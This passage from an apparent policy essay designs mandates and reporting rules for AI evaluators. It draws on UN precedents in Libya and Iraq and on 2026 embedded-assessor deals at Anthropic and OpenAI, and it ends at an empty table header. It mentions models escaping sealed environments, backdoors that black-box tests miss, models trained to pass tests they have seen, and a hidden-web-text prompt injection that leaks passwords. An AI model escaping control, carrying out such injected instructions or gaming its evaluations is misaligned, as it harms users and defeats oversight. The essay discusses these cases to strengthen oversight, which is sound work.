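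The interveners replied that civilians were in danger as long as Gaddafi could order attacks on them, so destroying his forces and command posts protected them. According to CTV News, the American ambassador, Susan Rice, said that NATO had prevented mass slaughter and that every Council member had known what the authorisation would involve. Her claim about what members knew has some merit. "All necessary measures" is the Council's usual phrase for war, and Russia did not use its veto, even though its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained on the night of the vote that nobody would say who would enforce the resolution or what the limits would be.

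But the interveners went beyond protecting civilians from attack. In April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO should continue its operations as long as he was in power. The resolution had no clause for ending the operation, so they chose an end point that suited them. In 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee of Britain's House of Commons concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change. This conclusion carries extra weight because Britain was one of the intervening countries.

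The resolution's specific prohibition held up better than its general permission, since no foreign army occupied Libya. Oddly, the resolution also required states to explain ship inspections more fully than air strikes. A state that inspected a ship for weapons had to report its grounds and results in writing, while a state that bombed a barracks only had to inform the Secretary-General of the measures it took.

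An overseer of AI could stretch its mandate in much the same way. Suppose a regulator's mandate allows all necessary measures to protect the public from one dangerous model. The regulator might decide that the public will never be safe while the developer's current managers are in charge, and keep the model off the market until they resign. Even if they should resign, the regulator would be using a power over a model to choose who runs a company. A list of permitted measures would prevent this better than a promise to act in good faith.

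### "Responsibility while protecting"

Brazil had abstained in the Security Council vote on using force in Libya, warning that force might do more harm than good to the civilians it was meant to protect. In September 2011 its president, Dilma Rousseff, told the UN that people talked a great deal about the responsibility to protect but little about responsibility in protecting. GPPi's *Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur* (2013) recounts how a group of young diplomats quickly turned the remark into a concept paper, which Brazil presented to the Security Council that November.

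*Responsibility while protecting* accepts that force is sometimes justified but asks for tighter control of it. It says the Security Council should set legal, operational and time limits on each authorisation. Interveners should keep to the letter and spirit of their mandate and never cause more harm than they were authorised to prevent. The Council should also monitor how they interpret the mandate and hold them accountable. This last demand is the most useful, because the Council had left the states bombing Libya to interpret their own powers.

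*The Responsibility to Protect and the Responsibility While Protecting* makes the legal criticism that Brazil mixed the rules on when a state may go to war with the rules on how it must fight, which could damage both. A mandate has to cover both kinds of rule, but it should state the consequences of breaking each. If an inspector copies files she had no right to take, her employer should punish her and delete the files. Her misconduct doesn't make a dangerous model safe, so it shouldn't automatically end a halt on that model.

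### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger can depend on how much computing power a developer uses, on what its model can do, or on something that has already gone wrong.

Computing power is the easiest measure to check. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An overseer that wants to hurt this model's developer could set the limit at 3 × 10²⁵, just above what a favoured competitor uses. It could get the same result less visibly through the counting rules. For instance, if only the disfavoured company produces much artificial training data, the overseer could count the computing power used to produce it.

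A lenient overseer can let the computing-power threshold go out of date by not updating it. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better methods and data let developers build more capable models with the same computing power.

A capability trigger tracks the danger more closely but gives the overseer more room to influence the result. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An overseer with an interest in the result could have influenced it by choosing whether to require the second round. The mandate should therefore fix the tests, the effort spent on them and the pass mark before anyone sees a result.

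An incident is harder to dismiss than a forecast, but waiting for one may mean waiting until people have been hurt. It also gives anyone who wants a halt a reason to cause an incident. Finke makes the same point about lifting restrictions, since if they end only after a period without incidents, someone who wants to keep them can cause an incident. A rival state could hire hackers to misuse a company's model and then cite the attack as grounds for shutting the company down. A government friendly to the company could instead classify a real escape as a testing error.

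A mandate that sets a limit on the number of incidents is easier to manipulate. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If every incident counted equally, a company's enemies could push it over the limit on their own. A mandate should instead specify the kind of event that counts, such as a model breaking into an outside computer without a human telling it to, and require someone other than the overseer to establish what happened.

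The three triggers work better together. Computing power can determine which developers an overseer must test, because it is hard to hide and known before a model is finished. A failed capability test or a confirmed incident can then justify a halt. An incident, such as a model escaping, should also be enough to bring a smaller developer under the mandate, even if it falls below the computing threshold.

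### Who gains from deadlock

A mandate with an automatic end date lapses unless people vote to renew it, while an open-ended one continues until they vote to end it. If the voters can't agree, an end date therefore favours the developer and anyone else who wants the restriction gone, and an open-ended mandate favours whoever wants it to stay, which may include the developer's competitors.

How much it matters whether a mandate expires or continues by default depends on the voting rule. On a panel of nine that decides by simple majority, with nobody absent or abstaining, one side always has the five votes it needs, so the default never applies. If a decision needs six votes, four members can block it, and the default then applies. The Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, so any seven members can block a decision even without a veto. To keep troops in Rwanda beyond two months,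 France would have needed a new resolution, which any other permanent member could have vetoed. Permanent members can also veto a resolution to end a measure, and this "reverse veto" had prolonged the sanctions on Iraq. It would have let any of the three permanent members bombing Libya block an early end to that mandate.

The Council did end the Libyan mandate, by a unanimous vote, as of 31 October 2011 (United Nations, 2011). By then Gaddafi was dead and the interveners had what they wanted. *UN votes to end NATO mission in Libya* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2011) reports that Libya's new leaders had asked the Council to keep the mandate until the end of the year. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether the Council could have stopped the bombing while the interveners still wanted to continue.

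An end date is the better choice when the overseer is likely to be too severe, as a rival would be. It is riskier when the overseer is a government that depends on the developer, because that government can let a justified halt lapse without defending the decision. A simple remedy is to require the government to publish its reasons whenever it doesn't seek a renewal. A developer may also try to delay tests until the end date passes, so days on which it refuses access shouldn't count toward the time limit.

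### How a longer restriction can end

An end date is harder to choose for a treaty than for an order against one company. Finke imagines an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap the computing power used to train any one model, and asks when they should raise the cap. He surveys older treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover members that want to leave.

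He compares several conditions for relaxing the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify but may arrive while AI is still dangerous, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing for a burst of development. Progress in safety research would track the danger more closely, but governments may disagree about how much progress is enough. They could appoint a council of experts to decide, though some would hesitate to sign a treaty that let outsiders overrule them. Another option is to wait until countries have set up a joint global AI project. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

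Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. The members would then need to agree to those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months, so that members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

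The plan sensibly avoids asking governments to define safe AI before they know how. Its weakness is that the cap ends if the members can't agree on conditions. A country that expects to win an unrestricted race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to end. Finke suggests that a subset of the members might be allowed to approve the conditions. This would stop a single country from blocking agreement, but the leading countries are the least likely to accept such a rule.

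The withdrawal clause also lets each member judge for itself whether events are extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and Russia couldn't stop it, whether or not the reason was good. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

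### A sample mandate

The following paragraph is an illustration, not the text of any law or proposal. It would let a national AI safety office halt a single training run, R, by a developer, D.

> (a) To keep the model in run R from escaping human control, (b) the Office may order D to halt run R and no other, if it applies the same tests to every training run in the country above 10²⁶ operations. (c) The order takes effect if two teams of evaluators, working separately with tests they lodged with a court before the run began, both find that a saved copy of the model can break out of a sealed environment without human help. (d) D must then stop the run within 24 hours, but may train separate copies to remove the fault and may continue all its other work. The Office may not copy, alter or delete the model. (e) The Office's director gives all orders in writing, and nobody with a financial interest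 in D or its competitors may take part. (f) The halt ends after 30 days, not counting days on which D refuses the evaluators access. (g) Three judges may extend it by 30 days, at most twice, if new tests show that the danger remains. If the Office doesn't request an extension, it must publish its reasons. (h) D may challenge the halt before the same judges at any time, and an inspector from outside the Office must report to them weekly on how the Office uses its powers. (i) The halt ends early if a repaired copy passes the tests the first copy failed and others of the same kind, or if the Office doesn't arrange these tests within seven days of D's request.

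The letters correspond to the clauses as follows:

- (a) Purpose. The Office can't use the halt to punish D for its politics or its prices, because neither has anything to do with an escape.
- (b) Covered parties. The order affects one run, but testing every large run makes it harder to pick on D. The 10²⁶ threshold decides whom the Office tests, not whom it stops.
- (c) Trigger. Lodging the tests in advance prevents the Office from trying new ones until D fails. Requiring both teams to agree protects D from a biased one, at the price that a lenient team could block a justified halt. A legislature more worried about leniency could let a third team break the tie.
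- (d) Permitted measures. D loses time on one model and nothing else. The ban on copying keeps the halt from becoming a way to steal a competitor's work.
- (e) Command. D knows whose orders to follow, and a court knows whom to question about them.
- (f) Duration. Thirty days is costly in a race where leads last only months, but D would probably survive a mistaken halt of that length. Refusing access gains it nothing.
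- (g) Renewal. The halt can last 90 days at most, plus any days of refused access. If the model is still dangerous after that, the Office needs a new mandate.
- (h) Review. The inspector looks for the kind of stretching that happened in Libya while the halt is still in force.
- (i) Exit. The Office can't raise its demands each time D meets them, or prolong the halt by putting off a test. The additional tests are there because D could otherwise train the model to pass the ones it had already seen.

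## Access to secrets and the duty to report

An evaluator can't judge a developer's work without seeing much of it, and it could use what it learns for itself, its funders or its government. A mandate can forbid evaluators to copy a model, but they learn a good deal without copying anything.

### What an evaluator needs to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes out first. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and can train the model on new data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change all the internal calculations.

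Black-box tests can easily miss a rare fault. If a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, an evaluator that tries 20,000 random requests has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault, and the public may send a popular model that many in less than an hour. Skilled evaluators don't choose their requests at random, but Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have still proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off. Training the model further on harmful material can bring out abilities that are normally hidden, which gives a better estimate of the worst it could do.

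Evaluators need documents too. If a model doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, or the developer may have instructed it to refuse. An evaluator who can't read the instructions may not be able to tell which. Better access also protects developers from false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a surprising test and look for an innocent explanation.

Developers have good reason to fear leaks. An evaluator with grey-box access can work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it sees. Its notes on how to get around a model's safeguards would be valuable to criminals. Knowledge that people carry in their heads is the hardest to keep from leaking. One of the evaluator's staff might learn at one company that an expensive training method had failed, then look doubtful when an engineer at a rival proposes the same method. She has copied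 nothing and may not notice what she has given away, but she has saved the rival months of work. A confidentiality agreement would forbid this, but nobody could prove that it happened.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think leaks are unlikely, and they expect safeguards used in other industries to keep it manageable. They may be right, but evaluators have mostly had black-box access so far, so there is little experience to confirm it. Charnock and colleagues also count harm to a company's reputation as a security risk if a model's worrying behaviour becomes public. Companies don't deserve protection from that, since exposing such behaviour is one of the purposes of oversight.

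### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Most people who knew how to do this worked for governments, and UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. Iraq also hid much of what UNSCOM was looking for, including, until 1995, a biological weapons programme. UNSCOM therefore turned to national intelligence agencies for help.

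In January 1999, Lynch revealed in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that American agents working under UN cover had listened to the military units that guarded Saddam Hussein. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999), the US government confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio messages, but said that UNSCOM had asked for it. UNSCOM wanted to know how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The Americans gave UNSCOM's leaders the relevant messages and kept the rest, which reportedly helped them choose targets when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. American officials blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard both its weapons and its ruler.

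A second operation was harder to defend. Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that the United States had also spied through UNSCOM's camera system, which monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites. From 1996, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept ordinary army communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. The United States told neither Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, nor his successor, Richard Butler. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, who disclosed little about his work, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Whatever the reason for the recall, it is hard for an inspector to question his government's other employees when that government can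 remove him.

Gellman's account relies on classified documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus found it hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. Butler reportedly said in private that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the White House would not say whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed. But American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control and decided to take it, because Iraq mattered so much and discovery seemed unlikely.

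Iraq had already stopped cooperating with the inspections in 1998, but the disclosures made it harder for inspectors to return. Iraq had long claimed that UNSCOM was a cover for spies, and now it had evidence. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Butler, whom Council members had criticised even before the scandal, announced that he would not seek another term.

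UNSCOM's technical work kept its value. Hans Blix, who led the next inspectorate, told the Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that the weapons questions UNSCOM had left open were "professionally justified". American self-interest had corrupted the conduct of the inspections and given people a reason to disbelieve findings that were largely sound.

### What the new inspectorate repaired

In January 1999 the Security Council asked a panel of experts how to restart the inspections. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had inspected Iraq's nuclear sites, so the inspectors were largely reviewing themselves. One member was UNSCOM's American deputy chairman. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA had told him about the hidden antennas so that headquarters staff wouldn't interfere. He did not return Gellman's calls.

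That December the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC. The vote was 11 to 0, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). The UN Security Council's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) shows what changed:

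- Staff: Most inspectors would be UN employees, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Experts on government pay could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval.
- Intelligence: Apart from the chairman, a single office would receive whatever governments offered. Intelligence could flow only towards UNMOVIC, never back.
- Reports: The chairman would report to the Council every three months at first, and could raise urgent matters at any time.
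- Publicity: Only the chairman, or someone he had authorised, would speak to the press.
- Internal checks: One official would look for weaknesses in UNMOVIC's work, and a unit of the UN Secretariat would audit it.

Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* (2000) that if he found inspectors working for other agencies, "I will throw them out". Under the old system, governments often paid the inspectors' salaries. A UN contract made their duty clear and let the chairman dismiss them, but an inspector could still hide a second employer.

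The rules on intelligence also had gaps. UNMOVIC could tell governments what it was interested in, so they could still learn something from its questions. Blix also let governments that provided tips decide whether inspectors could act on them. This protected informants, but a government could still steer inspections by choosing which tips to pass on.

The reforms did even less about equipment, in which the Americans had hidden their antennas. In its report, published in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), the panel favoured independent procurement of monitoring technology, but only "as appropriate", and UNMOVIC still planned to obtain equipment partly through governments. The panel had also suggested that a commission hear Iraq's complaints about inspections, perhaps chaired by a diplomat from a non-permanent member of the Council.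 The body UNMOVIC was given was chaired by Blix himself, and its listed tasks were to review the work and advise him.

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years, then gave way in September 2002 after appeals from Arab states and pressure from the United States. The following January, Saddam Hussein accused the inspectors of "purely intelligence work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors Are Spies, Hussein Charges* (2003). Blix rejected the charge. He reported that Iraq had opened every site his teams asked to see, but would not guarantee the safety of a U-2 spy plane on loan to UNMOVIC unless the inspectors met extra conditions. The threat of war probably did more to open those sites than the new staff contracts did. Saddam had his own reasons to accuse the inspectors, so his accusations don't prove that the reforms failed, but UNSCOM's history had made them easier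 to believe.

An AI evaluator could copy the best of these reforms by employing its own staff instead of borrowing engineers from governments or rival developers. It could accept an intelligence agency's advice on what to test without giving the agency anything in return. It would also need to know who built its testing software, a precaution that UNMOVIC's rules largely neglected.

### Checking a claim without collecting secrets

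Managed access lets an inspector check a claim while shielding secrets that have nothing to do with it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, if one country demands an inspection of another, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, or ask the inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of searching them all. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. Without this duty, a host could hide what the inspectors came to find. No country demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules were tested only in exercises during that time.

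An AI developer could use managed access to show that its training data contained no instructions for growing a dangerous virus. It could let evaluators search the data at its offices and take away only the number of matches. If it wouldn't let them search part of the data, it could let someone both sides trust search that part. Sometimes a developer offers only an assurance. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An assurance like this exposes almost no secrets, but the evaluator has no way to check it.

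A developer can also require evaluators to work in its offices and on its devices. Evaluators would read documents in a supervised room and use accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what the task requires. A log would record every file they open. These measures make copying difficult, but they also let the developer watch the evaluators at work. A developer that sees the test questions early could train its model to pass them. Evaluators therefore need to withhold some questions until the test begins, examine the computers they will use, and have their own copy of the log.

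Splitting an evaluation between teams limits what any one person can carry to a rival. One team could study how the model works and tell the testers only what they need to know. Anyone who had seen a developer's design would then stay off evaluations of its competitors for a fixed period. This does more than logs or locked rooms to contain what people remember, but an evaluator with 20 employees may not have enough people for it. Splitting the work can also hide problems that only someone who has seen both the design and the test results would notice. UNMOVIC faced the same difficulty and planned weekly meetings of senior staff to offset its need-to-know rule.

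Computers can confirm some claims without showing anyone the underlying data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries to do this. One way is to use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved. The developer could load its model and the evaluator could load its test, and only the score would come out. The same hardware could help show that the tested model is the one the developer later releases. But existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-funded government.

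A developer may also have to show that it hasn't secretly trained a model above an agreed size. It could keep a log of what its chips did, and inspectors could repeat a random sample of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak it. The difficult part is building a data centre that rival countries both trust. If 5 per cent of the log entries were false, checking 60 random entries would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If only one in a thousand were false, the chance would be about 6 per cent. A large secret training run would need many false entries, so it would be easier to catch than a small one.

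Inspectors could avoid reading any code by restricting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast connections inside the group but only a slow connection to other chips. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it would be of little use for training a large model with other groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology and physical access to check that nobody had removed the limit.

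They think most of the methods they survey would take years of research. Until then, they argue, inspectors can often make up for missing technology by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. But physical access also creates opportunities for espionage, and in Iraq a camera system concealed the antennas used for spying. Interviews and whistleblower protection need no new technology. An employee who tells an evaluator that managers skipped a safety test doesn't have to describe how the model works.

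Technical checks can't show that a model is safe. A sealed chip may prove that an evaluator ran a particular test on the right model, but if the test was poor, the score will still be misleading.

### Who should learn what

Findings are useless if they reach only people with a reason to ignore them, and can be dangerous if everyone gets them at once. The following rules would suit an overseer that a national law has authorised:

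| Recipient | What it should receive | When | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | The full findings, with enough detail to repair the fault | The same day for a serious danger, otherwise when the evaluation ends | The overseer, and only to protect confidential witnesses and unused test questions |
| The authorising body | The full findings, the evidence behind them, any dispute with the developer, and an account of the overseer's conduct | Within three days for a serious danger, otherwise every three months | Nobody, though it may have to read some evidence at the developer's offices |
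| Other regulators | Whatever concerns the risks they handle, such as cyberattacks or disease | At the same time as the authorising body | The authorising body |
| Other governments | A warning and advice on protection, without instructions for exploiting the fault | As soon as the danger could reach their people | The authorising body |
| The public | What the overseer tested, what it found and what it couldn't examine | Once a repair passes a new test, or after 90 days if that comes first; at once if people need to protect themselves | The overseer, on listed grounds and subject to appeal |

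The findings should go directly to the board, because managers may have promised customers a release date or be responsible for the fault. The authorising body needs the evidence as well as the verdict, or it can't tell a good evaluator from a careless one. If the overseer's only authority is a contract with the developer, however, the developer is the authorising body, and no outsider receives a report unless the contract provides for it.

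Overseers should report how certain they are and let the authorising body decide how much uncertainty to accept. UNSCOM could account for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported. Whether the other two justified continued sanctions was a political question. UNSCOM tended to treat its own verdict as decisive, whereas Blix told Arms Control Today that the decision belonged to the Security Council. Likewise, an AI evaluator can report that a model escaped from a sealed environment in two trials out of a hundred, but a body that answers to the public should decide whether that rate is acceptable.

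Deciding what to tell foreign governments is harder. A flaw in a widely used model can endanger people anywhere, but a detailed report could show a hostile state how to attack them. The intelligence services of the developer's own government may also be tempted to use the flaw to break into foreign computers. The office that decides whom to warn should therefore be separate from any agency that might use the flaw.

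### Redactions, corrections and the overseer's own conduct

Redaction can protect people by hiding the instructions for an attack, but it misleads them if it also hides the reason to worry. The grounds for it should therefore be limited to trade secrets, personal information, and details that would help someone cause harm, and should not include embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive material that isn't essential to the results, which is a sensible limit.

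The developer can propose cuts to the report, but someone else should decide on them. If the developer made the final decision, it could remove the most alarming findings by calling them trade secrets, which is why critics object to how much control OpenAI keeps in its agreement with evaluators. The Chemical Weapons Convention again offers a model. The inspected country sees a draft report within 20 days and may point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectorate adopts the suggested changes where possible, at its own discretion, and finishes the report within 30 days.

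Readers must also know when text has been cut from a report. For each cut, the report should give the reason, who asked for it and roughly how much text it removed. An evaluator might find that a model refuses 97 per cent of dangerous requests, but only while a separate filter is switched on. If the developer has the sentence about the filter removed, the figure is still correct but badly misleading. The evaluator should state whether a cut affects the conclusion, and refuse to endorse the shortened report if it does. The authorising body should keep the full version so that it can check the cuts.

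The developer also needs a chance to correct mistakes, because its engineers may know that the testers used an outdated copy of the model or misread an error message. Ten working days would be enough for most reports. The developer could correct facts and publish a reply next to the findings, but it couldn't rewrite the conclusions or delay the report by failing to answer. Urgent warnings should go out immediately and be corrected afterward if necessary.

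An overseer should report on its own conduct too, as France had to do during its operation in Rwanda. The report should list the tests the evaluator dropped, the access it asked for and didn't get, any breach of confidentiality, and every time it shared information with a funder, a government or another developer. Self-reporting can cover only what an overseer's leaders know, and UNSCOM's chairmen knew nothing about the antennas. But according to Gellman, some of UNSCOM's technical staff had noticed unexplained radio bursts from the ground when American U-2 planes flew overhead. A duty to report unexplained events, and an outside inspector to follow them up, might have exposed the operation sooner.

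### One flaw under four reporting rules

Suppose an evaluator working inside a developer, D, finds a serious flaw in an unreleased model. Hidden text on a web page can make the model send its user's passwords to a stranger. D's engineers already use the model in their own work, and D plans to release it on day 30. On day 10, a regulator's tests show that a rival's public model has the same flaw. By day 28, both companies have repaired their models and the repairs have passed new tests.

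| Reporting rule | D's board | Authorising body | Other regulators | Other governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tells only D's managers | When the managers choose | Only if D tells it | Only if D tells them | Only if D tells them | Only if D publishes |
| The evaluator tells the board and the authorising body | Day 0 | Day 3 | When the authorising body chooses | When the authorising body chooses | When the authorising body chooses |
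| The evaluator and the authorising body follow the staged timetable | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Day 28 |
| The evaluator tells everyone at once | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |

If only D's managers know, they can repair the model or release it on day 30 with the flaw still in it. The evaluator can resign in protest, but a confidentiality agreement may stop it from saying why. The regulator would have no reason to test the rival's model on day 10, so the flaw in that model might go unnoticed until criminals found it.

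If the authorising body also knows, it can use any power it has to delay the release. But it could keep the flaw secret because the government depends on D's products or wants to use the flaw for spying, and the rival's customers would remain exposed.

Immediate publication prevents both kinds of concealment, but it lets criminals learn of the flaw four weeks before the repairs are ready. D's own engineers and everyone using the rival's model would be at risk from the first day.

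The staged timetable gives the companies time to repair their models and sets a date for making the flaw public. The regulator, not the evaluator, should warn the rival, so that the rival learns about the flaw without learning how D builds its models. The mandate should fix the 90-day limit and let only a court extend it, because otherwise a government that wanted to exploit the flaw could keep postponing publication. The drawback is that the rival's customers get no warning between day 10 and day 28. If criminals started using the flaw on day 12, the authorising body would have to warn the public that day, even if no repair was ready.

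## Evaluators admitted by the companies

A reporting timetable with fixed deadlines requires a law. The embedded assessors who have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 have had no such law, so they have worked under whatever terms each company would accept. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices with access to systems the public can't use.

### The September pledges

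On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *We must slow the pace*). They would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) adds that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

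Altman answered the same day that having evaluators with "employee-like access" was "a great idea" and said "we will do the same." He didn't say how long they would stay, what they would see or who would control their reports.

Amodei wants these evaluators to do more than catch lapses. According to The Indian Express, he thinks companies will find it easier to set common safety standards if someone inside each company can verify that it keeps them. For that to work, an evaluator has to report to people outside the company and examine more than a few questions the company chooses.

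"Employee-like" access is a loose standard unless it specifies which kind of employee, since a receptionist and a chief scientist have different access. Anthropic specified its risk-assessment teams. In October, according to Mother Jones, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. Under that proposal, someone investigating how a model learned to deceive would see the training code but not payroll records.

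### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The September announcement promised access "comparable to an employee's", but the details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks pooled or government money should fund such work in the long run, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports.

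The agreement with METR, announced in October, is much more specific. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned models.

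Anthropic did not offer all of these terms from the start. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That appears to conflict with the September promise of no editorial control. An unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks, and the final terms come close to the promise.

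The ban on information about architecture is the largest exception. It limits leaks to rivals, but some safety questions depend on a model's design. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, METR might notice that the written reasoning had become less informative but be unable to find out why.

METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

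- On the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is on this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.
- On the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- On the highest, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

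An evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish doesn't fulfil Amodei's pledge, however good its work. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

Little has been published yet by which to judge the new access. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. But it had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, long before it had desks in the building, so these reviews don't show how much working there has added.

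### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It went further in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, letting two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine an internal system that monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

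OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators, METR and Redwood, had no independent right to disclose any redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important. The evaluators had agreed to these terms, and UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports their explanation that the pilot wasn't meant to give full public transparency. They expected future evaluations to be more open.

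METR got better reporting terms that summer for a separate investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment from OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Such a statement reveals no company secrets, and it helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report. OpenAI accepted it in an investigation of a public scandal, which suggests that the pilot lacked one by choice rather than for security reasons.

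### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model as it works. Transluce's terms in the table come mainly from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the parties at length, and from press reports, including Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash means that the table gives no term, though the agreement may still have one.

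| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
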